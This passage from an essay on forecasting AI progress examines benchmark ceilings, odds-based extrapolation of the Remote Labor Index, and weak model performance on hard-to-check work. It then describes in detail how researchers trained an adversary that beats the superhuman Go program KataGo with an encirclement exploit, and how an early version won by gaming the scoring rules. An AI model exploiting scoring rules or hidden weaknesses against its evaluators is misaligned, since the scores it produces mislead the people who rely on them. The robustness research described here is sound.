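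METR's own tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than that, of which Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time. Because so few tasks were left to separate strong models from stronger ones, the 95 percent confidence interval on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Go ranks have the same limitation because they stop at 9 dan.

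Percentage scores have a ceiling as well, which makes their trends hard to read. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data work. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

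The score rose 16.5-fold in thirteen months, doubling about every 3.2 months. At that rate it would pass 100 percent in early spring 2027, which is impossible. Odds, the number of projects an agent completes divided by the number it fails, are a better scale for a score like this. They rose about 27-fold, from 0.026 in 2025 to 0.70 in 2026. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would reach about 95 percent in November 2027. This is still a very weak forecast because it uses only two points. The score also jumped from 21 to 41 percent between models of the same year, so the forecast depends heavily on which release is used as the second point.

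### Success at work that is hard to check

A new benchmark can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the measures showing a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The group warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

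METR's November results are consistent with this. Besides the longer tasks, METR tested models on some that required judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A researcher choosing what to study next may wait months to learn whether the choice was good, so there is little feedback to train a model on.

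Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks its own staff had done, and none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The two best models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On the real tasks, graded by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The index doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between them. The test was small and relied on Epoch's own idea of good work, but it found faults that benchmarks seldom penalize. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding.

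In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, he found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Some of this gap must come from the comparison itself, since staff choose which tasks to give a model and a benchmark's tasks are fixed, but the gap is still too large to ignore. A horizon of 27 hours on well-defined, checkable tasks is a poor guide to how long an employee can leave a model alone with an ordinary assignment.

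### Beating a superhuman Go program

A high rating can hide weaknesses, and the clearest example comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learned mainly through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had, and is far stronger than any person. In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues announced that they had trained an "adversary" program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary ran a tree search that used KataGo's own network to generate KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that worked against KataGo, whether or not they would work against a good player.

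An early version of the adversary exploited the scoring rules. It passed when KataGo evaluated the game as already won, and KataGo passed too. The adversary then won under a strict count that included stones any human would treat as dead. Go players objected that this was barely a win. The researchers then trained a version that won by capturing stones in the ordinary way. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman. KataGo still lost 72 percent of games when it ran ten million simulations per move.

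The adversary builds a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a very large group. One proposed explanation is that a convolutional network passes information from point to point, so information travelling around a ring returns to where it started and the network counts the same open points twice. In 2016 Baudiš had bet that AlphaGo would collapse in a complicated race between groups, which is roughly this kind of weakness.

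The adversary plays badly otherwise, and amateurs can beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe this, because a 97 percent score against KataGo would place the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself far above the amateurs who beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. Jean-loup Gailly had done the same to HandTalk in 1998 after giving it a 20-stone handicap, so the fault was not new, and twenty years of progress in ratings had not removed it.

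Wu began training KataGo on positions of this type. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others. The second alternated between training a new adversary and training KataGo to resist it, and the third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models. All three offered some protection against the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat the defended programs 91, 81 and 78 percent of the time, mostly with new forms of the same encirclement. The result fits the slow progress on altered images in Steinhardt's contest. Average performance has improved quickly, but performance against an opponent who searches for weaknesses has improved much less.

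This matters for forecasts about systems that people will attack on purpose, because their worst performance is more important than their average performance. It doesn't change the date of Lee's defeat, because he lost playing ordinary Go.

### When a trend is usable

Trend forecasts have done best when the measure stayed the same, the forecaster knew how far away the target was, effort grew steadily, and nobody changed the method. Chess ratings before 1997 came close to meeting all four conditions, which helps explain why Levy correctly predicted when a computer would beat the champion. The table applies these conditions to the main forecasts based on trends or measured scores.

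| Forecast | Stable measure | Known distance | Steady inputs | Same method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go champion, made in 2014 | Mostly | No | No | No | 5 to 8 years too late |
| Atari median for 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Largely | Right, with extra computing |
| MATH score for 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 13% forecast, 50% achieved |
| SWE-bench Verified for August 2025 | Doubtful near the top | Yes | No | Largely | 85% forecast, 75% achieved |
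| METR horizon for November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Partly | 7 hours forecast, 27 achieved |

A measure has to mean the same thing at every level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this ideal to temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter, and argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. If he is right, models whose progress looks exponential on one measure could show steady progress on another. Elo ratings come closer than most, since a 400-point gap always implies the same odds, though KataGo shows that even those odds hold only between players of the usual kind. A forecast of the measure itself, like Brundage's for Atari, avoids part of the problem but tells the reader only about that measure.

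Forecasting when an event will happen requires an estimate of how much progress is still needed. Bostrom had a fair estimate of how fast Zen was improving, but no good estimate of how much stronger the champion was. The Atari, MATH and METR forecasts didn't need an estimate of the remaining gap, because each predicted a number on the same scale as its data. That estimate becomes necessary again when such a number is used to predict an event, such as the day an AI can do a freelancer's job.

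Forecasting from a trend requires steady inputs, and modern AI breaks this condition more often than any other. Ape-X used more computing power, and DeepMind brought a large team to a game that pairs of programmers had worked on. METR's study of Anthropic raises a harder problem. Mowshowitz reports its estimate that abilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. If so, the input grows with the output, and a curve with a constant doubling time is wrong. A forecaster could instead assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on how much less, which a few years of noisy data can't establish. *AI 2027* had a curve of this type, and GPT-5 fell below it.

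A forecaster can check the first two conditions beforehand, but the last two are themselves forecasts about budgets and ideas. The simplest protection is to forecast over a short period. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has a 15 percent chance each year of a change in method large enough to break the trend. The trend then has an 85 percent chance of lasting one year, but only about a 20 percent chance of lasting ten (0.85 to the tenth power). Any constant annual risk compounds in this way. Even Brundage's one-year forecast of Atari scores needed a large increase in computing power to be right.
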